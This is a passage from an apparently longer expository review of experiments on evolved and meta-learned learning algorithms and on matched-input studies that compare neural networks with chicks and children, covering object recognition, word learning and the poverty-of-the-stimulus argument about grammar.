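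Those specifications are very short, but the researchers had already used a known solution to narrow the search. For this test they allowed only the operations that solution needs and fixed the length of each part to match it. With all 65 operations and no fixed lengths, good programs would be much rarer.

On harder data, generated by small neural networks with random weights, random search found nothing, but evolution did better. At each step the computer picked a few programs from the population, copied the best one with a random change and deleted the oldest in the population. When every candidate faced data from the same network, evolution copied that network's weights into the program, which then had nothing to learn. When candidates faced data from up to 100 different networks, no fixed set of weights would work, and evolution found a program that learned the weights by backpropagation,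 the standard way to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error.

The researchers then lifted most of the restrictions and started from empty programs, using 10,000 processor cores. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of small photograph or two handwritten digits. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a small neural network on pairs that had not been used in the search. The best program overall scored 84.1 per cent on full-size versions of the photographs, compared with 82.2 for the neural network and 77.7 for a linear method. It also did better than both on three other sets of pictures. It adds noise to its inputs, multiplies inputs together, keeps its weight changes to a standard size and sums its weights during training. Engineers had already invented versions of all these techniques.

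The winning program had 26 instructions, and 17 remained after a computer deleted the ones with no effect. Specifying an instruction's operation and memory addresses takes roughly 15 bits, so the shorter version is about 250 bits long, plus a few constants. The program is short and it learns, but it is less clearly general, because every test was a choice between two kinds of picture, and the researchers had to retune the constants for larger pictures. Larger pictures were a worse problem for some other evolved programs, which could do very badly on them until someone rewrote a line by hand. For example, one program set its learning rate equal to the length of a certain vector, which happened to be about right for the small pictures used in the search.

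### Rules for changing synapses

A program that is short in AutoML-Zero's language can be long when written as operations that neurons perform. Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks*, searched for learning rules written in terms closer to biology. They simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, and evolved formulas for how the strength of a connection changes. The formulas had a fixed maximum size and could use only quantities that might plausibly be available at a synapse.

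In one task, a "student" neuron had to match the voltage of a "teacher" neuron that received the same input. About half of the runs found a rule that worked well, and two of them found exactly the rule that researchers had earlier derived by hand:

Δw = η(v − u)s

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, η is a fixed learning rate, v and u are the voltages of the teacher and the student, and s measures recent spikes arriving through that connection. The rule is a form of gradient descent that strengthens recently active connections when the student's voltage is too low.

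Other runs produced rules that looked more complicated, such as η(v − u)s(2u − 1)/v. Jordan and colleagues worked out by hand that this rule is almost the same as the previous one with twice the learning rate, because u and v were large and nearly equal in this task, which makes (2u − 1)/v close to 2. They suggest that a penalty on length would have removed the unnecessary terms during the search.

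A task without feedback gave less uniform results. A neuron had to detect a pattern of spikes that recurred among random ones. One successful rule strengthened a connection whenever the two neurons fired close together, in either order. Another strengthened it only if the input neuron fired first, and weakened it if the order was reversed. Both worked about equally well, so knowing what an animal can learn may not be enough to tell which rule its synapses follow.

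These rules are even shorter than the AutoML-Zero program, but each covers only one part of a learning system. The researchers supplied the network, the teacher and the signals that the rule could use. They evolved a separate rule for each type of task, and chose tasks for which good rules were already known. The experiment therefore supports the claim that synapses could learn by simple rules, but it did not test whether one rule could work for many types of task or whether the rest of the brain is simple to specify.

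### A learning rule stored in a neural network

Other researchers have searched for reinforcement learning rules, which an agent uses to learn from rewards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as the value function, which predicts future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a later search at Google DeepMind that used hundreds of agents learning in parallel.

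Their rule, DiscoRL, is itself a neural network. It takes a record of an agent's actions, its predictions and the rewards it received, and determines how the agent's own network should change. The rule started with random weights, so at first the agents learned nothing useful. The researchers then repeatedly calculated which small changes to the rule would have made the agents perform better, and made those changes. Some of the agents' predictions had no preset meaning, and over time these came to anticipate events such as large rewards.

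The researchers found the first version of DiscoRL using 57 Atari games, and it could train agents in two other collections of game environments without further changes. They found a second version using 103 environments and tested both versions on three unfamiliar games. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including some where agents see and do very different things than in the games used to find the rule. It also improved as the researchers used more environments to find it. This is stronger evidence of generality than AutoML-Zero's transfer from one set of pictures to another.

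DiscoRL may not be simple, at least compared with hand-written rules for reinforcement learning, which take a few equations. Asystemoffields reports in *disco-103*, a version of the rule for a different software library, that it has 754,778 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 24 million bits, nearly 100,000 times the length of AutoML-Zero's best program.

The rule may have a shorter description. The search didn't reward brevity, and 32 bits per number is probably more precision than the rule needs. The discovery process is also reproducible, so a program that repeated it would output the same numbers, but that program would have to contain all the games. Distillation, which fits a second model to the behaviour of the first, is one way to look for something shorter. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways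 of finding learning rules. These included distillation, networks like DiscoRL and suggestions from language models, according to AIMS CDT's *Alex Goldie receives ‘Outstanding Paper for Scientific Understanding in Reinforcement Learning’*.

Even at 24 million bits, DiscoRL would fill less than half a per cent of the human genome's capacity. A set of 103 innate solutions, one for each environment, would be shorter only if they averaged less than about 234,000 bits each. So DiscoRL may be compact compared with the alternatives, but it is poor evidence that the best general learners are simple in absolute terms.

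### When learning is worth the trouble

AutoML-Zero produced a learner only when the tasks varied. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out more exactly when a search should produce one. They imagined an agent that chooses between two levers T times in its life. The safe lever always pays 0. The risky lever's average payout is fixed within each life, but across lives it has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ, which measures how varied the agent's possible environments are.

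Suppose the agent tests the risky lever n times, then decides whether to keep using it. Its expected total is

−n + (T − n) × G(n)

where G(n) is the average payout per pull after the decision. More tests make the decision more reliable, but each costs 1 on average and leaves one fewer pull in which to benefit. In the easiest case a single pull reveals the lever's average exactly. The table shows how long a life must then be for that one test to pay.

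| Variation between worlds (σ) | Chance that the risky lever is better | Shortest life in which testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 per cent | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16 per cent | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31 per cent | 4 pulls |

When individual payouts are noisy, the agent needs more tests and a longer life. If the payouts are noisy enough, the best policy is to always pull the safe lever, even though the risky one may be much better. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that evolution should hard-code behaviours that work in nearly every environment and behaviours that an animal could not learn in time to benefit. The second kind is a problem for the universal learner hypothesis, because an ability can vary in usefulness and still not be worth learning.

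They then trained neural networks on the same problem under many combinations of variety, noise and lifetime. Most networks explored where exploring was mathematically the better strategy, and pulled only the safe lever elsewhere. The researchers also trained 1,000 networks close to the boundary between these two cases, varying only their random starting weights. Some became learners, while others never tried the risky lever. An outer search can therefore produce either strategy by chance, at least when the two earn similar rewards.

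The same pattern appeared in a small maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, while the locations of the other two changed from one life to the next. Networks trained for short lives went straight to the small reward. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium one, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the largest. All of them did worse when their lives were longer or shorter than those they had trained for.

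### From memorising to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues varied the number of tasks instead. They made each task from a standard set of handwritten digits by randomly mixing the pixels and shuffling the labels. A transformer received a series of labelled examples and had to label the next one. Its weights did not change during a test, so it could improve only by using those examples.

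With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. With at least 8,192, it began to learn new tasks from the examples. After 99 examples, a transformer trained only on digits could label unfamiliar scrambled digits with 73.7 per cent accuracy and pictures of clothing with 62.2 per cent. Gradient descent scored 70.3 and 50.8 per cent with the same number of examples, and guessing would score 10 per cent.

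The learner did much worse on colour photographs, scoring 19.4 per cent. Its score rose to about 45 per cent when the researchers first passed the pictures through a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. The general procedure therefore benefited greatly from specialised knowledge of pictures, which in an animal could be innate or come from earlier experience.

Kirsch and colleagues also trained an ordinary network that saw one picture at a time and so could not learn from examples during a test. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, so each extra task took up a roughly constant amount of storage, as a separate innate module would. A system that can learn new tasks does not need this extra storage for each one.

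However, small transformers did not switch to learning. Those that did switch needed a large working memory to hold what they had learned so far, and the size of this memory mattered more than the number of weights. A brain could have a large working memory without a long specification by repeating one type of circuit.

### Searches that build the answer in

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) ran a search that explicitly favoured simplicity and produced innate behaviour. They evolved only the wiring of their networks. To test a network, they gave all its connections the same strength, tried six values for that strength and averaged the scores. In most comparisons between networks, they also favoured the one with fewer connections.

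The resulting networks could swing up and balance a pole, make a two-legged figure walk and drive a simulated car without training. On the pole task, one network averaged 515 points when all its connections had the same random strength, compared with 7 for a conventional design. Training every connection separately raised the scores to 932 and 918 respectively. Another network recognised about 92 per cent of handwritten digits with untrained weights. The networks still depended on some consistency between connections, and the pole score fell to 57 when each connection had its own random strength.

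A preference for short designs selects the smallest design that passes the test, and therefore does not necessarily produce a learner. In this experiment the test gave the networks no chance to learn, so the result is not evidence that evolution favours instinct over learning. It does show that quite small circuits can hold useful innate skills, as evolved modularity requires.

A 2026 simulation selected networks for how well they performed after training. It trained each network briefly with gradient descent, scored it, and bred from the best. The offspring inherited the weights their parents had before training, with small random changes. In one task, the networks had to associate things such as canaries with their attributes. After 4,000 generations, a network made at least as many errors before training as an unselected one, but it could master the task in 148 rounds of training instead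 of 1,597.

The bred networks appeared to start with no knowledge, but their starting weights held information that made one subject much easier to learn, even though the learning rule had not changed. This makes it harder to infer from a newborn's helplessness that its initial system is simple. However, the networks could inherit every weight, which is more than any animal's genome could encode. The researchers also tested the networks on the same task they had bred them for, so the faster learning may not extend to other tasks.

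### How much the designers supplied

In all of these experiments, people chose the tasks, the language for writing candidate algorithms, and when to stop the search. The table lists what three of the searches produced and what was built into each.

| Result | Length | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for a student neuron (Jordan and colleagues) | Two operations on three inputs | The neurons, the teacher, the three inputs and the learning rate |
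| Best AutoML-Zero program (Real and colleagues) | About 250 bits, plus constants | The training loop, the memory and operations such as matrix multiplication |
| DiscoRL (Oh and colleagues) | About 24 million bits | The agents' networks, the games and the structure of the rule's own network |

The programming language can make a learning algorithm easier or harder to find. AutoML-Zero's programs had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately, whereas a programmer can write one layer and repeat it. But a single instruction could multiply two matrices, so simple neural networks could be written as short programs. A search in a different language might have found a different kind of learner or found none.

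The designers also made the search favour short programs. Learn could have at most 45 instructions, and mutation removed instructions twice as often as it added them. The computer stopped any program that took more than four times as long as a plain neural network. These are sensible ways to save computing time, but they mean the shortness of the results cannot be evidence that evolution favours short learners.

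Researchers then simplify the programs they find. To explain the best AutoML-Zero program, Real and colleagues deleted parts of the code, checked whether accuracy fell, and left out the parts that made no difference. This is a legitimate way to learn how a program works, and the shorter version gives a tighter upper bound on its complexity. But evolution produced the longer version, and useless instructions can matter to later evolution because a mutation may put them to use.

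Recent work brings in more human knowledge. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model generates new update rules as working code. This allows much larger changes than adjusting the numbers in a fixed type of rule. But language models are trained on code that people wrote, so they will tend to generate rules that programmers find natural. Such a search may be an excellent way to find better algorithms, but it is weak evidence about what blind mutation would find.

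### Whether better algorithms grow longer

Sceptics about a simple theory of intelligence argue that algorithms do not usually get simpler as they improve. Their best example is matrix multiplication. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n²·⁸¹, and later methods need fewer than n²·⁴ when n is large enough, but they are much harder to describe. Sceptics suspect that intelligence is similar. Many problems share some structure, but each also has its own regularities, and a system that exploits enough of them may become a long list of methods with no simple core.

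Defenders of simple learners reply that a short procedure can discover complicated methods, as the code that trains an image-recognition network does. This answers the objection for knowledge that an individual can acquire within a lifetime, but it does not show that the best learning procedure is itself short.

The evolved rules for synapses give some idea of how the two are related. In a task where a neuron received a reward of +1 or −1, the simplest successful rule scored 216. It was

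Δw = η(R − 1)E

where R is the reward and E records which connections might have contributed to the neuron's response. Another rule replaced the 1 with a quantity that rises from 0 to 1 with experience, so the neuron learns from success at first and later mainly from failure. This scored 242. Making the learning rate fall as the neuron improved raised the score to 256. A considerably longer rule scored 255.

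Most of the performance came from the short rule, and additions to it brought smaller gains and eventually none. If learning in animals is similar, evolution would probably find a simple rule first. But selection can spread even a one per cent improvement, so the rule would acquire many refinements over hundreds of millions of years. The human learning process could therefore have a short core and still take a great many bits to specify in full.

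### The conditions for a simple general learner

The tasks have to vary in ways that a fixed response cannot handle, and there must be too many of them to store separately. Variety also seems to help a search find better learners. In a smaller version of the AutoML-Zero experiment, Real and colleagues counted how many of 30 runs produced a program that beat a plain neural network on photographs. None did when the search used only digits, 13 per cent did when it used only photographs, and 27 per cent did when it used both. The samples are too small to be sure that the last two figures really differ.

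Each individual also needs enough time to learn and then benefit, and enough memory to keep what it learns. Even a general learner may have adaptations to the conditions in which it evolved. When Real and colleagues started from a working neural network and allowed little training time, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell during training, compared with 3 of 30 when they had more time. With very few examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved to add noise, which helps keep a learner from fitting accidental details, and none did so with ten times as many examples.

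For a learning algorithm to be simple as well as general, something has to keep it short. In AutoML-Zero and the synapse experiments, the researchers set a limit. The only limit on DiscoRL's length was the fixed size of its network, and it became general but not simple. In natural selection, no programmer caps the number of instructions, and the genome's capacity is a far looser limit than the ones in these experiments.

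Finally, the search must be able to reach the learner through steps that are useful in themselves. AutoML-Zero's evolutionary search succeeded where random search failed because it could build on partial improvements. Kirsch and colleagues found that transformers trained on very many tasks could make almost no progress for about 35,000 training steps before they suddenly began to learn. When the researchers made one way of labelling the pictures much more common than the rest, the delay disappeared. The transformer first memorised the common case and then became a general learner. If evolution works in the same way, innate solutions to frequent problems could be a step towards general learning, and animals with some specialised circuits might evolve it more easily than animals with none.

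## Experiments that give artificial learners the experience of a child or animal

Children master most of their language's grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to figures cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Large language models train on trillions of words, and each trillion is 20,000 times what the child heard. That much text can rule out wrong generalisations that a child has to avoid in some other way. In matched-input experiments, researchers remove this advantage by giving an artificial learner roughly the same experience as a child or an animal. They then test both on the same ability and compare the results.

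If a network with no built-in knowledge of objects sees what a chick sees and learns to recognise objects as well as the chick does, then that ability does not require innate knowledge of objects, although the chick may still have it. Failure is harder to interpret. The network may lack innate knowledge that the animal has, its general bias may be worse than the animal's, or the recording may leave out something the animal used. None of the experiments below fully matches the conditions under which a child or animal learns, so the interpretation of each result depends on what differed.

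### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber with two display walls. For the first week, the chick sees only one object, a virtual one that turns through a 60-degree range of viewpoints, and imprints on it. In the second week, one wall shows this object from a new angle and the other shows an unfamiliar object. A chick that recognises its own object spends more time beside it. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) explains that the two objects have the same size and colour, so those cues don't help. Showing the familiar object from a new angle can also change the image more than replacing it with the unfamiliar object does. The chicks still recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of viewpoint.

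Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a simulated animal around it. A camera on the animal's head recorded 80,000 images at ten per second, a little over two hours of viewing. They trained transformers on these images without labels. The learning rule made the network's internal descriptions of two images more alike if the images came within 300 milliseconds of each other, and less alike otherwise. This works because images so close in time usually show the same object, even though the object's image on the retina changes constantly.

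Transformers with three or more layers matched or beat the chicks. Performance rose steadily with the number of images, and untrained networks did worst. Convolutional networks, which are biased towards patterns among neighbouring pixels, scored 7.3 per cent higher than these transformers, so that bias helps with this task but isn't needed to match the chicks.

The comparison is least fair in how the networks gave their answers. A chick walks towards its object, but a network only produces a list of numbers for each image, so Pandey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those numbers, using 11,000 labelled images of both objects. Chicks get no labels and don't see the second object until the tests begin. In the easier version, the classifier was trained on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. When it was trained on only one, the networks still performed about as well as the chicks. With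 no labels, they did better than chance, which is a weaker result.

The chicks and the networks received roughly comparable amounts of data. If a brain learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds and a chick is awake for half the day, it takes in about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in a week. The networks went through their 80,000 images 100 times, or 8 million presentations, though most were repeats.

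The networks also had no control over what they saw, while a chick chooses where to go and what to look at. To give agents this control, *A newborn embodied Turing test* used additional networks, one to choose movements and others to supply an internal motive for them. A chick is born with a motive to approach things and stay near them, which the experiment with transformers left out. That experiment therefore supports the claim that a chick can learn to see objects with a general procedure, but it does not explain why the chick approaches them.

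### Through a child's eyes

Researchers cannot control everything a child sees, so they record it with cameras attached to children's heads. The SAYCam collection has about 400 hours of these recordings from three children. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained standard networks on a sample of a child's visual experience, with no labels and no built-in knowledge of particular domains. They concluded that networks can learn broadly useful visual representations this way. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) trained networks on recordings from one child between the ages of 6 and 31 months. These networks could then learn categories of action from a few labelled examples. Networks trained on video also represented objects more accurately than networks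 trained on still images from the same recordings, so the order of the frames carried useful information, as it did for the networks in the chick experiment.

In both studies, a network learned representations that were useful for a later task, but it needed labels to learn that task. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) removed this step in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a network on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the patches in a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network needs the few patches from the second mainly to infer what has moved.

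The researchers then used the network's predictions to perform tasks it had never been trained on. To find the outline of an object, for example, they shifted one patch of it and checked which other parts the network predicted would move with it. Given two images taken from slightly different positions, the network identified the farther of two points with over 90 per cent accuracy. It also scored close to 100 per cent on most parts of a test about what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

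The standard version of V-JEPA2, another general network that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, did well on the test with the hand. V-JEPA2 did much worse when the researchers trained it on the children's recordings instead. Neither network had innate knowledge of objects, and both had the same data, so the difference between them came from their architecture and what they had to predict. A general learner may therefore succeed on a child's data even if another has failed.

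However, Aw and colleagues designed a separate way to extract each kind of answer, using their own knowledge that parts of an object move together. A child would have to learn that or be born with it. The test also leaves out object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, because the network compares only two frames and has no memory beyond them. Psychologists who believe in innate knowledge of objects often cite early signs of object permanence, so the experiment does not address an important part of their case.

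Learning what words refer to has proved harder. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on images and the accompanying speech from 61 hours of one child's recordings, and it learned to link some words to objects. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two types of network on a much larger collection, with 863 hours of video and 673 hours of speech, and used a wider test of nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction. Both performed near chance. When trained on a similar number of captioned photographs, the same types of network nearly matched a standard network trained on images and text from the web.

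Lin and colleagues measured how well the words in each collection matched the pictures, on a scale from 0 for random pairings to 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and the children's recordings 0.01. Parents talk about things that are not in view, such as lunch while the child looks at a shoe. The network used to compute the scores learned from web images and may miss some matches in blurred video from a camera on a toddler's head, but the children's recordings also scored very low (0.06) with a second network.

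Children nevertheless learn words from this experience. They may use weak evidence better, or they may have evidence that the recordings lack. A child can see where a parent is looking, point at something to hear its name, or ask for a shoe and see whether someone brings it. If an innate tendency to follow a parent's gaze directs the child's attention to the few useful moments, a small addition to the genome could greatly reduce the amount of data the child needs. The experiment does not test this, because neither network had any social contact.

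### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for innate knowledge concerns grammar. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the grammar they end up with, so they must be born with constraints specific to language. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
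2. What the child hears is limited and sometimes misleading, and it fits many of the wrong rules too.
3. Children reliably find the correct rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a purely general learning procedure could do this.
5. So children must have innate biases specific to language.

The standard example is the yes-or-no question. "The man will leave" becomes "Will the man leave?", and a child could infer from this either that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front or that the main clause's auxiliary verb does. For "The man who did read the book will leave", the first rule gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?" and the second gives the correct "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Sentences that distinguish the rules make up less than 0.1 per cent of speech to children by one count, and 0.22 per cent of the child-oriented text that Yang and colleagues used. Even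 so, most children follow the second rule by about the age of five.

The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest, because a procedure may exist even if it is not obvious. Anne Hsu, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi developed a reply from the theory behind Solomonoff induction. An ideal learner looks for the grammar that gives the shortest combined description of the grammar itself and the speech heard so far. A grammar that allows too much spreads probability over sentences that nobody says, so the sentences people do say take more bits to describe. The learner can therefore discover what is ungrammatical without anyone correcting its mistakes.

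English speakers often shorten "want to" to "wanna", but not in "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person who will laugh. Suppose a simple grammar allows "wanna" everywhere with a probability of one half, and adding the exception makes the grammar 50 bits longer. In each sentence covered by the exception, the simple grammar gives "want to" a probability of one half, while the longer grammar gives it a probability of one. The longer grammar therefore saves one bit per sentence and makes up for its extra length after 50 sentences. A child who hears one such sentence a week would hear 50 in about a year, and a child who hears one a month would take a little over four years. These numbers are illustrative, but real children judge such sentences much as adults do by about age four.

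The reply turns a claim about what is impossible into a question of how many bits it takes to describe a rule and how often the child hears relevant sentences. But the ideal learner compares every computable grammar, which no brain can do. The figure of 50 bits also depends on the reference language. If the child's brain describes the exception briefly because it has innate concepts of clauses and subjects, then Chomsky's innate grammar is part of the reference language. Experiments with learners that a computer can run avoid the first problem and make the second easier to study.

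### Language models on a child's supply of words

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one correct sentence and one that contains an error, such as a mistake in agreement. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual adults score close to 90 per cent.

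Bazin and colleagues compared the results of the first three rounds with those of related studies. The best model was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns to predict both the next word and words hidden in the middle of a text. It scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, scored 75 per cent after 100 million. A general change in how a model learns therefore seems to have reduced the data needed by more than 90 per cent, although GPT-BERT also used different texts and the rules did not limit how often a model could reread them.

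In 2025 the organisers limited training to about ten passes over the data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that a child cannot replay a conversation dozens of times, though they accept that memories may contribute to later learning. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first, but the best results again came from new architectures and training objectives. Some models did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on far more data, but they remained well below human scores on a broader set of tasks that test understanding.

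Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 BabyLM round added Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by May the best scores on the grammar tests were 80.75 per cent for English, 81.70 for Dutch and 78.60 for Chinese. For models trained on 10 million words, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.19 per cent for one with 12 million adjustable numbers, compared with 65.23 for a GPT-2 ten times its size. A smaller learner with a better design can thus outperform a larger one trained on the same amount of text.

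BLiMP mostly covers grammar that a child hears every day, so it is not a good test of Chomsky's argument. Yang and colleagues built a test of it from four constructions that linguists often cite. Besides questions and "wanna", it covers reflexives ("The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself") and islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot come out of, so "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical. They also trained the models on text without the sentences that directly support the right rule, so the models had to rely on indirect evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for transformers and for children, whose results come from earlier studies.

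| Construction | Model, 10 million words | Model, 50 million words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 56 | 54 | 38 (about 3 to 4½) | 80 (about 4½ to 6) |
| Reflexives | 53 | 65 | 58 (4 to 4½) | 89 (6 to 6½) |
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 55 to 67 (3 to 4) | 78 to 93 (4 to 5) |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 85 | No figures by age | No figures by age |

The children acted out sentences or produced their own, while the models compared pairs, so the percentages are not directly comparable and the trends are more informative. Children improve greatly on questions within about two years, while the models stay just above chance even with 100 million words. On reflexives, the models improve more slowly than children and reach only 73 per cent with 100 million words. Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference.

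These results count against the strongest form of Chomsky's argument, because general learners made some progress with indirect evidence alone. But a score of 56 per cent is far below what a learner that knew the rule would get. GPT-5.4 scored over 90 per cent on every part of the test, so a transformer can learn these distinctions, but it trained on far more words than any child hears.

### Two readings of the same models

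In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, because they acquire grammar without innate grammatical rules. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) drew the opposite conclusion from networks trained on a child-sized dataset, about 10 million words of conversation with children. They tested rare sentences such as "Which letter did you file without reading?", in which "which letter" is the object of both "file" and "reading". In English, a question word at the start of a sentence normally can't be the object of a verb in a phrase like "without reading", but it can if it is also the object of the main verb. The networks did little better than chance, which Lan and colleagues take as evidence that the input is too poor for a learner without the right innate bias.

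Piantadosi's argument is good evidence that a general procedure can learn grammar from enough text, but weaker evidence about children, because the best models were trained on thousands of times as many words as a child hears. The networks that Lan and colleagues tested were trained on fewer words than most children hear by age five, which estimates put at 6 to 60 million. Lan and colleagues also tested only two kinds of network, and Aw and colleagues' work on vision shows how much the choice of network can matter. Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor establish that innate grammar is necessary. Wilcox and other organisers of BabyLM (2025) are more positive, writing that its first round showed that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible means.

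The training data still differ from a child's. They are text already divided into words, whereas a baby hears a continuous stream of sound. Only 29 million of the 100 million words in the main 2025 collection come from conversations with children, and much of the rest comes from books, subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia. The models have no body, no needs and, in the main tracks, nobody to talk to. The 2025 challenge let some models learn from a larger model's feedback, but they generally did worse than models trained without it.

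Bazin and colleagues also point out that the choice of training text makes little difference to the models. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. They think this shows that models and infants learn differently, because a good model of an infant should be sensitive to the kind of language infants hear. However, the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that child-oriented text helped with some constructions, especially "wanna", which rarely appears in Wikipedia. Children also vary in what they hear. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, adults rarely speak directly to young children, who still learn to talk.

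### Impossible languages

A learner that is too general may learn things that no child could. Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks principles that all human languages seem to follow, for example by placing the word for "not" after a fixed number of words, whatever the sentence's structure. Chomsky has argued that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones and so reveal nothing about the human capacity for language.

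In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of English, and found that the model learned real English more easily. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found the same in a similar test. Its model's final error was 0.83 on natural English, 1.63 on a version with an odd-or-even rule for negation, and 1.81 on reversed English. This experiment trained only one model on each language, so it could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

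Results from other languages are less clear. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, although the advantage shrank when the alteration only shuffled nearby words. A model with something like innate human grammar should learn even the hardest real language more easily than an impossible one, but GPT-2's results did not separate real from impossible languages when compared across languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that each real language was about as hard for a model to learn as its own impossible versions.

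Bowers (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, adds that the impossible languages GPT-2 has difficulty learning are more complex or more random than English, and that it learns some of the others easily. A general preference for simplicity would explain this without assuming any knowledge of language. Hunter (2025) objected that Kallini and colleagues never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. That comparison would be a better test, because a rule that counts words may be just as short as one that refers to phrases, and human languages use only the second kind.

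The results suggest that a transformer has some useful bias for language, but not the same bias as a person. A small addition to a general learner could explain the difference, without a large set of innate rules. If the brain's reference language describes nested phrases briefly and word positions at length, a general preference for short descriptions would lead children to rules about phrases. Such a reference language might also help with actions and plans, since they too have parts within parts.

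### Adding a bias without adding a learning rule

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) built such a bias into a network's starting weights. They began with a program that defines simple artificial languages and produces short definitions more often than long ones. In each of 25,000 rounds, they drew a language from this program, trained a copy of the network on a sample of it, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that its copies would do better on new sentences. The outer search here is the repeated adjustment of the starting weights, and a learner's lifetime is the training of one copy.

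The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from a few examples, as a Bayesian model with the same preference for short definitions can. Unlike the Bayesian model, it could also learn from a large amount of ordinary English, and it handled recursion (phrases inside phrases of the same kind) better than a standard network. Within each lifetime, it learned by ordinary gradient descent, as the standard network did, and differed from that network only in its initial weights.

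In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) reran McCoy and Griffiths's network and dispute that it contains a Bayesian prior. They argue that a prior keeps influencing a learner for as long as it learns, whereas starting weights only give it a good place to begin. McCoy and Griffiths trained their network on each language for 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it began to memorise its examples and did worse on new ones.

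They also compared how much data the network and the Bayesian model needed. In one language, every sentence has some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. The Bayesian model got a perfect score on the 25 most common sentences after 10 examples. The network scored 0.83 after 10 and reached a perfect score only after 1,000. In a simpler language with just a's and b's, the network trained on 1,000 sentences with up to 16 of each letter. It could then continue the pattern correctly up to 38 but not beyond, while the Bayesian model had learned the rule and could continue it to any length.

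People also lose track of deeply nested sentences, so failing at 39 does not make the network a poor model of a child. The dispute over the word "prior" matters less here, because favourable starting weights are an inductive bias whether or not they count as a prior. The experiment therefore shows that an outer search can add an innate bias about language without changing the learning rule, so an innate bias is not evidence of a separate mechanism for learning language.

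The bias adds to the length of the whole initial system. The network that Well and colleagues tested has at least 12.5 million weights. Listing them at 32 bits each takes 400 million bits, about 6 per cent of the human genome's capacity. The program that writes definitions is far shorter, and together with the training procedure it determines the weights. But a genome cannot train a brain on 25,000 languages before birth, so it would need compact wiring rules with the same effect.

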